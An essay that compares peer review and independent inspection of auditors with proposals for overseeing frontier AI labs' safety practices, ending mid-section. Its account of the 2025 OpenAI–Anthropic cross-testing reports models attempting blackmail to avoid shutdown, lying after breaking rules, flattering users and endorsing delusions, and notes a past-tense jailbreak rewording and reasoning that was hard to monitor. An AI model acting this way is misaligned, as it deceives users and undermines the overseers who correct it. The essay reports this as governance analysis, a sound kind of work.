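# Peer Review or Independent Inspection for AI Labs' Safety Practices: What the Accounting Profession's Record Shows

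## How auditors have been checked, by each other and by inspectors

An audit is an outside accountant's examination of a company's financial statements, ending in a published opinion on them. The United States has used two systems to check the quality of audits of public companies, whose shares trade on the open market. From 1977, audit firms checked one another under a peer review scheme run by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In 2002, Congress gave the task to an independent inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Researchers have studied both systems at length, and *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) draws on 47 of their studies. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar question about who should check their safety practices, and the accounting record bears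 on the answer.

Audits need to be checked because the people who rely on them cannot judge their quality. Investors read the auditor's opinion but do not see the working papers, which record what the auditors tested and found. A careless audit of an honest company produces the same opinion as a careful one, and the difference shows only if the accounts later prove wrong. The audited company also pays the auditor. Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, paid Arthur Andersen $1 million a week for auditing and consulting in the year before it went bankrupt, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). An auditor that displeases such a large client has a lot to lose, and the investors who would benefit from a stricter audit are not party to the contract.

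### From the scandals of the 1970s to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Audit firms at first reviewed one another only sporadically, in reviews that large firms organised after disciplinary actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Pressure for a firmer system grew in the 1970s. Löhlein traces it to the accounting frauds at Equity Funding and Penn Central, which drew attacks in Congress. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), also cites several large bankruptcies and mid-1970s reports of American companies bribing foreign officials. In 1976 a congressional subcommittee called for an inspection programme under the GAO, the SEC or a special agency, but the proposal did not win a majority.

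In September 1977, the AICPA created the SEC Practice Section, a division for audit firms with public clients, and required every member firm to undergo a peer review at least once every three years. It also set up a Public Oversight Board of five outsiders, funded by member firms' dues, to oversee the reviews. The threat of legislation did not end immediately. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, note a June 1978 proposal in Congress for an outside regulator closely resembling today's PCAOB.

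Membership in the Practice Section was voluntary, and too few firms joined. After another run of corporate failures in the 1980s, large firms wanted to make peer review compulsory, but small firms opposed it. The SEC threatened to start a government inspection programme if the profession kept refusing. AICPA members rejected compulsory review once before accepting it in January 1988. By 2002 the Practice Section had about 1,300 member firms, which according to GAO audited more than 99 percent of US-based companies registered with the SEC. Government inspection was the stated alternative both when the profession adopted peer review and when it later made it compulsory.

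Deloitte & Touche carried out Arthur Andersen's last review, examining 240 of Andersen's audits for the year to 31 August 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. Less than a week before the closing meeting of the 2001 review, Enron announced that it would restate four years of audited accounts.

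According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), Deloitte's reviewers then sampled audits from Andersen's Houston office, which had primary responsibility for Enron and which they had not selected before. They read Andersen's policies and training material on the subjects behind the restatement, including energy trading contracts and special purpose entities (separate companies set up for a single purpose, such as holding assets or debts). They also tested the same subjects in three other offices. They did not review the Enron audits. Andersen already faced a lawsuit over them, and reviews under the AICPA's standards typically left out any audit in litigation.

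Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean opinion in December 2001. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists Deloitte's criticisms of the documentation on some audits, of communication with clients' audit committees and of the letters in which clients' managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. The Public Oversight Board's staff had spent about 700 hours watching the review and agreed with the outcome. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents related to Enron.

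The Andersen review is weak evidence of collusion between firms, but better evidence that a review of systems could end in the top grade while one of the firm's largest audits was failing. Critics saw firms protecting one another, and Lennox and Pittman quote a former SEC chairman who in 2002 called the process "too incestuous". But Deloitte's opinion covered Andersen's quality control system, meaning its policies for hiring, training, supervision and checking, and under the AICPA's standards such an opinion gave no assurance about any single audit. The litigation rule kept the reviewers away from the one client everybody was asking about, and it would also have stopped a reviewer with no ties to the profession. The oversight staff, who were not Andersen's competitors, reached the same conclusion as Deloitte, though their board's chairman had been an Andersen partner until 1981.

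Support for the peer review scheme was weakening anyway. In January 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that SEC staff had drafted a critical study of peer reviews at the five largest audit firms. According to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which relayed the story, the staff believed that the reviews often contained major mistakes and the final assessments often ignored them. The SEC abandoned the study after Harvey Pitt, who had worked as a lawyer for all five firms and for the AICPA, became its chairman in August 2001. The newspaper had no specific information that Pitt had cancelled the study, and because it was unfinished, outsiders could not test its findings. Also in January 2002, Pitt announced a plan for a new regulator without consulting the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board voted to disband, citing Pitt's announcement and earlier obstruction by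 the profession.

News of fraud at WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen had also audited, added to the pressure on Congress. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* became law on 30 July 2002 and ended the profession's control over how public company audits were checked.

### One peer review, step by step

Under the AICPA's rules, set out in Melita and Jones's *SECPS reference manual* (2000), an audit firm could ask the AICPA's Peer Review Committee to appoint a review team, take a team from an association of audit firms, or engage another audit firm directly. The firm under review paid in every case. Löhlein reports that more than 90 percent of firms chose to have another firm review them. Two firms could not review each other, the reviewing firm normally needed a clean report of its own, and the same partner could not lead a firm's review more than three times in a row.

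The review took place every three years and covered one year of the firm's work, with the year agreed between the firm and the review team. The team began by judging how likely the firm's audits were to fall short of professional standards, first assuming that the firm had no quality control system and then taking into account the system it had. The higher the risk, the more offices and audits the team had to examine. It aimed for a cross-section weighted towards higher-risk work, but had to include certain audits, such as that of at least one public client that had paid the firm more for consulting than for its audit, and that of any new public client whose previous auditor had resigned or had disagreed with it over the accounts.

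The firm could withhold an audit from review for a legitimate reason, such as a lawsuit or a client's refusal. The review team then had to decide whether the explanation was reasonable and look at other work by the same supervisors. Practice was looser than the rules. A fifth of the reviewed firms surveyed by Russell and Armitage (2006) had been able to choose which audit was reviewed, according to Löhlein's summary.

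Reviewers read working papers and interviewed staff. When something looked wrong, they wrote it up on a form, and the firm investigated and replied in writing. If the two sides could not agree on a serious matter, it went to the Peer Review Committee. The review did not cover what clients had paid or how the firm paid its own people.

At the end the team met the firm's leaders for an "exit conference", normally with a draft of the report in hand, and issued the report within thirty days. It could give one of three grades:

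- **Unmodified.** The clean grade. A letter of comments usually came with it, describing weaknesses that left more than a remote possibility of substandard work.
- **Modified.** The firm's quality control system, or its compliance with that system, was too weak to give reasonable assurance that its audits met professional standards.
- **Adverse.** The worst grade, for egregious cases.

Reviewers seldom gave either of the two lower ratings. The Peer Review Committee, made up entirely of volunteer accountants, then decided whether to accept the report. It could send the team back for more information, ask for a revision, or require the firm to pay for a follow-up visit. Accepted reports went into a public file. The profession had few other means of enforcement. It could not compel anyone to produce records or testify, and its heaviest penalty was expulsion from the Practice Section. In December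 2001, a hearing panel expelled a firm that had received an adverse report and had not carried out the remedies it had agreed to.

### One PCAOB inspection, step by step

An inspection, unlike a peer review, is a check backed by law and carried out by a body that the firm neither chooses nor belongs to. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the PCAOB inspects an audit firm every year if the firm regularly reports on more than 100 public companies. It inspects firms with 100 or fewer at least every three years, with a few exceptions.

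The inspectors choose which audits, and which parts of each audit, to examine, and the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that inspectors make most selections by assessing where the accounts are most likely to contain a serious error, and make the rest at random so that firms cannot predict them. Because most of the sample comes from riskier audits, the share of inspected audits with faults is not an estimate of the share among all audits.

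For each part of an audit, the inspectors read the working papers and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still suspect one, they send the firm a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides what goes into the report.

The most serious published findings, in Part I.A of the inspection report, are that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it gave it. Part I.B lists other breaches of the PCAOB's standards and rules, and Part I.C lists apparent breaches of the rules on auditors' independence from their clients. The report names the audit firm but identifies the audited companies only by letters, and it reproduces any written response from the firm. A Part I.A finding does not by itself mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often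 cannot tell whether they were, because they work from the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, without direct access to its managers or books.

Inspectors also examine the firm's quality control system, and they cover matters that peer reviewers did not, including how the firm evaluates, pays and disciplines its partners. The PCAOB makes its criticisms of that system public only if the firm fails to address them within twelve months. If inspectors find possible misconduct, they can refer it to the PCAOB's enforcement division or to the SEC.

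Lennox and Pittman compared the two systems on several of these points. The table compares the pre-2002 peer reviews of firms with public clients to today's inspections.

| | AICPA peer review, to 2002 | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Usually partners and managers of another audit firm | PCAOB employees with no current job at an audit firm |
| Who chooses the checkers | Usually the firm under review | The PCAOB |
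| Who pays | The firm under review | Public companies, through a levy |
| How often | Every three years | Every year above 100 public clients, otherwise at least every three years |
| Who chooses the audits | The reviewers, though the firm could withhold some | The PCAOB alone |
| Partners' pay | Outside the review | Open to inspection |
| Overall grade | Unmodified, modified or adverse | None |
| Criticism of the quality control system | Public | Public only if the firm fails to fix the problem within twelve months |
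| Heaviest consequence | Expulsion from the Practice Section | Sanctions by the PCAOB, or referral to the SEC and other authorities |

The inspectors who replaced peer reviewers under the 2002 change were employed and paid by different bodies, but they also visited large firms three times as often and published a different kind of report. Any difference in results between the two systems therefore cannot be attributed to independence alone.

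### What kind of body the PCAOB is

Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment; administrative provisions*, the PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation, not a U.S. government agency. Lennox and Pittman call it "quasi-public" because the SEC appoints its board and must approve its budget and rules. Public companies fund it through a levy proportional to their market value.

Congress designed this structure to guard against capture, in which a reviewer's judgment shifts toward the interests of those it reviews or of whoever controls its budget and appointments. The profession's dues had funded the old Public Oversight Board, and in May 2000 the Practice Section refused to pay for special reviews that the SEC had asked the board to do. Audit firms have no such power over the PCAOB, but the SEC does through its control of appointments and the budget, which became an issue during the PCAOB's upheaval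 of 2025 and 2026.

The inspectors work for the PCAOB full time. In 2004 it said they averaged 12 years of experience in public practice. Some accounting scholars still doubted that their knowledge could be as current as that of practising partners, and described the reform as trading expertise for independence. Whether that trade lowered the detection rate (the share of existing faults that a reviewer finds) is an empirical question.

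Peer review continues, but the AICPA has turned its programme towards audits of private companies. Many audit firms now undergo peer review for their private-company audits and inspection for their public-company audits. The PCAOB's inspection programme also remains active, and on 19 November 2026 the board invited comment on a rule that would make its inspections of broker-dealers' auditors permanent.

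### The same question about AI labs

A lab here means a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often call such a company a "frontier developer". Its safety practices are what it does to find and limit dangerous behaviour and misuse of its models. Before release, staff test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or works around instructions. Security teams try to stop outsiders from stealing the model. Managers decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. Once the model is in use, the lab monitors for abuse and for behaviour that the tests missed, and must investigate and fix whatever goes wrong.

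Much of this work is as hard to see from outside as an auditor's working papers. The public sees the model and whatever the lab chooses or is required to publish about it. A lab that looks hard for dangers may also find reasons to delay its own product, while much of the benefit of that search goes to other people.

There are four proposals for who should check AI labs. The first is lab-to-lab review, in which one lab examines another's models or safety practices. This is the closest to accounting's peer review. The second is a supervised industry body, a private organisation that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's oversight, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for US securities brokers. The third is private AI auditors, independent organisations that check a lab's safety claims using non-public information. The fourth is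 government inspection, by a body with legal powers that the lab neither chooses nor belongs to. The closest counterpart in accounting is the PCAOB, although it is legally a private organisation.

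## The case for letting labs review one another

Labs can check one another in several ways, and an argument for one does not always apply to another. A lab can test a rival's model by giving it questions and tasks and recording what it does. It can review the rival's safety practices by reading internal records and interviewing staff, much as accounting's peer reviewers read working papers. Labs can also share information, such as a warning about a new kind of attack, without examining each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but there appears to be no public case of a lab reviewing a rival's practices.

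### Why a rival might make a good reviewer

The case for lab-to-lab review starts with expertise. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that judging a model's risks takes detailed knowledge of its training data, training techniques and safety tests. Labs keep much of this secret, and some of it exists only in their staff's working experience. Government rules on hiring and pay make it hard to recruit people who could interpret such details, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Thomas uses these points to argue for a binding industry body, but they support lab-to-lab review just as well. The person most likely to notice a weak safety test may be someone who built a similar one at a competitor a few months ago. Labs also own the computing power and software that large tests require.

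A second argument for peer review is that engineers may speak more candidly to peers than to government inspectors. Admitting to a counterpart from another lab that a test was rushed risks some embarrassment, but telling an inspector could lead to a penalty, since inspectors such as the PCAOB's can refer possible misconduct for enforcement. The usual precedent is the nuclear industry's peer reviews. The argument remains untested for AI labs, because the one public exchange involved experiments on models and no interviews about how either company works.

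Review can also spread good methods. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had tested OpenAI's models in areas OpenAI had not prioritised, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and that this helped show whether the models' good conduct carried over to unfamiliar situations. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, favours more such work and thinks it increasingly important now that AI is entering a "consequential" stage (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*).

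Labs can start reviewing one another without waiting for legislation, which matters in the United States. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, reports that in September 2026 President Trump vehemently opposed any effort to impose limits on AI, and Congress was unlikely to pass any of the pending proposals before the end of the year.

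Finally, a disaster at one lab would probably hurt the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and investors frightened by one company's accident would probably also sell shares in its competitors. Audit firms were punished together after Enron and WorldCom, when every firm with public clients lost the right to be reviewed by its peers, including firms that had audited neither company.

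Audit firms also had a common interest in avoiding disaster in 2001, yet Deloitte still gave Andersen a clean opinion. That shared interest does not stop a company from cutting corners when it expects its competitors to do so. Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to abandon a safety guarantee for new models because, the company said, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

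### The 2025 exercise

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August and called the exercise the first of its kind. Anthropic published its report the same month on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The other lab's models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
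| Main subjects | Following instructions in the right order of priority, resisting jailbreaks, factual accuracy, scheming | Cooperation with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Methods | Existing in-house tests with minimal changes | Thousands of simulated conversations run by Claude-based agents, hand-built scenarios, and 50 open-ended investigations of each model |

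Each lab also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Both relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, because these would have interrupted the tests, but kept the protections trained into the models.

OpenAI found that both Claude models guarded confidential instructions well, matching its own o3 with a perfect score on a test in which simulated attackers tried to extract a password. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. o3 and o4-mini answered more often and gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones.

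The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The test consisted of 60 forbidden questions, asked in about 20 disguises. Rewriting a question in the past tense, as if asking about history, worked best against Claude. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which sometimes marked a tactful redirection as a failure. This is good evidence for the expertise argument, because a less experienced tester might have reported the gap as a real difference between the companies.

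To test for scheming, OpenAI used 13 simulated tasks that it had designed with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Each task tempted the model to break a rule and then gave it a chance to lie about what it had done. OpenAI ran every task 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall, with o3 and Sonnet 4 scheming least. Opus 4's written reasoning was harder to monitor than o3's. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this explicitly, whereas Opus 4 often misled the user without using such language.

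Anthropic's tests produced more alarming results. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm. They gave detailed help with requests about drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little or no persuasion. All the models from both companies would attempt blackmail to keep themselves running when a scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. All showed some tendency to flatter users, and in the worst cases models endorsed the delusions of simulated users who seemed paranoid. Anthropic still judged that no model was egregiously misaligned, and rated o3 better than its own Opus 4 on most measures.

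The results for o4-mini are the best argument for having a rival lab do the review. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, o4-mini generally resisted disguised requests, but when Anthropic's simulated users asked for help directly, as they often did, it complied. Because the two labs tested differently, they found different behavior in the same model. Neither lab seems to have marked the other down for commercial advantage, since each reported areas where its competitor did better.

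It is less clear how much each lab learned about its own models. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. The exercise also cannot yield a detection rate, because nobody knew how many faults the models had.

Expertise in building one model did not always carry over to testing another. Most of Anthropic's tests used software that did not follow OpenAI's recommended way of running its models, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, which may have biased them. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming tasks against its own smaller models. For one test of conflicting instructions, it gave Claude the exact prompts people had written to defeat OpenAI's models, so the test may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. OpenAI concluded that more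 standardised testing software would help, and said that independent evaluators such as the US and British governments' AI testing institutes were particularly valuable for this.

Neither lab examined how the other protects its models from theft, decides when to release them, uses them internally or handles incidents. The models were already on the market, and OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-5, before the results came out, so no result could have delayed a release. In accounting terms, the labs tested each other's products but did not inspect each other's working papers or quality control systems. The AICPA would not have accepted the arrangement as a peer review, because its rules did not let two firms review each other.

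### What the labs have done since

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a brief Chinese summary of that article, gives the main terms. Earlier in 2026, the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each would have had access only to the other's commercially released models, through the ordinary programming interface. Each promised not to keep the other's data.

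*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contract stage, for reasons that remain unknown. The idea still has prominent supporters. Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab SpaceXAI, has floated a similar proposal, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Such a system needs no law, but the failed deal shows the weakness of that arrangement, because either company could walk away without explaining why.

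On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He gave few details, though some headlines presented this as the three labs joining forces. In the remarks Bloomberg reported, he spoke of working together "to prioritize safety" and of companies helping each other, but did not describe any testing of one another's models or any review of practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment. On the public evidence, this is a discussion among competitors that might later lead to mutual checks.

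In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered outside evaluators, but not competitors, a much closer look inside their companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

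The labs also have a standing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. As of April 2026, its members included every major lab except Musk's, according to Thomas, and its work included coordinating how members manage risk. Membership is voluntary, no statute gives the Forum powers, and no government agency oversees it, so it cannot compel a lab to open its records or accept a reviewer's findings. Even accounting's peer review scheme had more authority over its members, since reviews were compulsory and it could expel them. The Forum could organise reviews if its members agreed, but at present it is a place for cooperation and exchange.

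### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and labs worry that working together on safety could bring an investigation by the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Even a mistaken fear of prosecution may lead a company's lawyers to advise against cooperation.

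The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do. A joint pause in development carries the most risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent one, and *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some legal experts think it could count as an illegal restriction of output. Testing a competitor's model doesn't restrict anyone's output. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 without a special exemption, and both Lehane and Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before working on safety. Lehane pointed to airlines, which may share sensitive information for safety. Other commentators cite guidance from the Obama administration that lets companies share information to defend against cyberattacks.

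The legal risk of lab-to-lab review grows with the power it gives reviewers. If a reviewer could delay a competitor's launch, the arrangement would start to resemble an agreement to limit output. A test with no consequences for a lab that does badly carries the least legal risk, but it is also the least likely to change what a lab does.

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to create a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source in the Bloomberg story. The exemption would help labs warn one another, but a full review of one lab's practices by another would involve a good deal of information outside that list.

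Other critics object to the labs' motives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because this could shield them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". A one-off exchange of tests between two labs gives them little power over anyone else, but the criticism would be stronger against a permanent scheme in which the largest labs certified one another and customers or regulators came to require the certificate. Ehsan warns that such an arrangement could keep out newcomers without making models much safer.

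### Trade secrets and legal liability

A reviewer from a competing lab may learn things that help their employer. According to Ehsan, privileged access reveals a model's abilities, safeguards and failures to the company best equipped to exploit them. A tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation.

The terms of the abandoned 2026 agreement largely answer this objection for model testing. Any paying customer can already query a released model, and the promise not to keep data addressed distillation directly, though each side would have had to trust the other to honour it. The drawback was that the most advanced models, which were still unreleased, could not be tested.

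Such terms would be of little use in a review of safety practices. To judge a lab's security or its release decisions, reviewers would need to see its defences, its internal test results and its plans for future products. American audit firms let competitors read their working papers for a quarter of a century, but the scheme had so many members that a firm could look for a reviewer that did not compete for its clients. Thomas expects an industry body for the most advanced AI to have perhaps a dozen members, almost all direct rivals.

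An independent evaluator can still leak a lab's trade secrets, but unlike a rival lab, it has no competing model to improve with them. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

Legal liability gives labs a further reason to refuse. Musk has said that if a lab released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Supporters could welcome that liability because it would make a warning hard to ignore. But it would also encourage labs to avoid reviews or keep the reviewers' worst concerns out of writing, and much of the candour expected between practitioners would be lost. Lawsuits had already weakened peer review in accounting, as the Enron audits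 showed.

Ehsan adds that the first lab to accept cross-testing creates a written record that its competitors avoid, and that a rule binding every lab would remove this disadvantage. But someone would need the authority to impose that rule, so the labs could not set up the system entirely by themselves.

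## The case for an industry body under government supervision

A supervised industry body would have the authority that voluntary lab-to-lab review lacks. Labs would pay for it and help run it, but they would have to join, and a government agency could overrule it. Most proposals take FINRA, the securities brokers' regulator, as their model. FINRA and the PCAOB both answer to the SEC, but brokers help govern FINRA, while audit firms have no seats on the PCAOB's board.

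### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm cannot trade securities in the United States without joining FINRA. According to Thomas, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Its rules cover areas including how firms treat customers, supervise employees and keep records. The SEC has to approve any substantial change to these rules, a process that usually takes a few months and includes public comment. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. For example, a change to FINRA's fees in April 2026 took effect as soon as the SEC (2026) received the filing.

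FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC can add to, delete or cancel FINRA's rules, and it requires a majority of the board to be independent of the industry. Public governors currently outnumber industry governors by 12 to 10, as Thomas notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Federal law lets the SEC censure FINRA, limit its activities or withdraw its registration if FINRA fails to enforce its rules. The Constitution requires some of this supervision, because under the private nondelegation doctrine a private body's rules cannot bind anyone without government approval.

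### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA for AI on 29 April 2026. His first version would have given legal powers to the labs' existing Frontier Model Forum. On 3 June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) instead proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced models.

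The government's approach was changing quickly. At the start of June, an executive order asked AI companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story.

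By the end of July, the government had lifted both sets of restrictions after informal negotiations. Because there was no agreed test for models, a lab could not know in advance what would satisfy officials, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had asked for too much or too little. Thomas's proposal came before this episode, but the labs' complaints about the episode helped bring the idea into the White House.

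Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed on 25 June with a plan for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). At first, the FARO would oversee yearly audits of whether each lab had followed its own published safety framework. Labs would hire the auditors, who would work from a predefined set of documents and send their final reports to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits voluntary.

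Google names the PCAOB among its models, but the audits it proposes have more in common with the AICPA's peer reviews. The lab would choose its own auditor, who would be limited to predefined documents and so couldn't pursue suspicions as freely as a PCAOB inspector can. The audits would also be less open than peer reviews, whose reports were public.

On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would test the models themselves. Labs would volunteer models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, no one could deploy a frontier model in the United States unless it had passed. The body would at first consult the labs when developing tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret from the labs so that nobody could tune a model to pass.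 It could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator, similar to FINRA, that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, which President Trump had not yet seen. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes a Treasury plan under which the body would report to a Treasury official instead, so the plan may have changed or circulated in more than one form.

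| | Thomas, July version | Google | Hassabis | Plan attributed to Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | An agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government, no agency named | The SEC in one account, a Treasury official in another |
| Source of money | A levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Check before release | Compulsory safety tests | The lab's own statement that it followed its framework | A review, voluntary at first and compulsory later | Unclear |
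| Check on the lab's practices | Examination by the body's staff | Yearly outside audits | Encouragement to adopt best practices | Unclear |

### Where the plan stands

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create the body, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order had stalled by late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall* (Hess, 2026). In mid-September, Trump pushed back against calls for AI safety regulation three times in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026).

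On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modelled on FINRA. By 28 September the project was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The next day Trump previewed a "self-policing" pact for the industry that left open how anyone would enforce it, as Gold and Talcott reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026). There appears to be no executive order or statute creating a supervised body.

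Without a statute, a Standards Authority would lack the features that give FINRA its force. A lab could refuse to join, and no agency could rewrite a weak rule or punish the authority for ignoring a violation. The closest precedent in accounting would be the AICPA's Practice Section of 1977, which firms joined voluntarily while Congress considered something stricter.

### Thomas's design

Thomas's July article is the most detailed of the plans, and it assumes legislation. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) would have to join. Only a handful of models on the market exceed that threshold. It measures the scale of training, which only roughly indicates what a model can do, so Thomas, like Google, expects a capability test to replace it. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members would have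 an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote.

In April, Thomas wanted every lab to have a board seat. By July, he preferred to have the labs elect a smaller group of industry governors, with two or three more independent governors than industry ones. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

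A new governor would need support from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would let the industry governors block anyone they expected to be strict, so the independent majority would be less independent than its number of seats suggests.

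Once the body had met its minimum legal duties, its members would have little reason to write more rules. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body failed to respond adequately. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can already order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard, but cannot impose consequences if the response is poor. Giving the supervising agency a power to rewrite rules, like the SEC's, would fill that gap.

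The body's examiners would be separate from the staff who design its safety tests, so they would have less reason to defend a test that was not working. They would audit a lab's practices from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only inside a lab would also have to pass the tests. These requirements would cover much of what OpenAI and Anthropic left out when they tested each other's models in 2025. The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the supervising government agency would handle suspensions of released models and large fines.

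Companies that sell computing power would fund this system through a levy, within limits set by Congress, and would pass the cost on to their customers. No single lab could then pressure the body by threatening its funding. The PCAOB's levy on public companies follows the same principle. The separation between those who pay and those who are inspected would be less complete in AI, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

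### Speed, pay and politics

Compulsory rules would make caution less of a commercial disadvantage, because a lab that spent longer on testing would know that its American rivals had to do the same. A government regulator could also impose such rules, so the case for an industry body depends on what that body could do better than a regulator.

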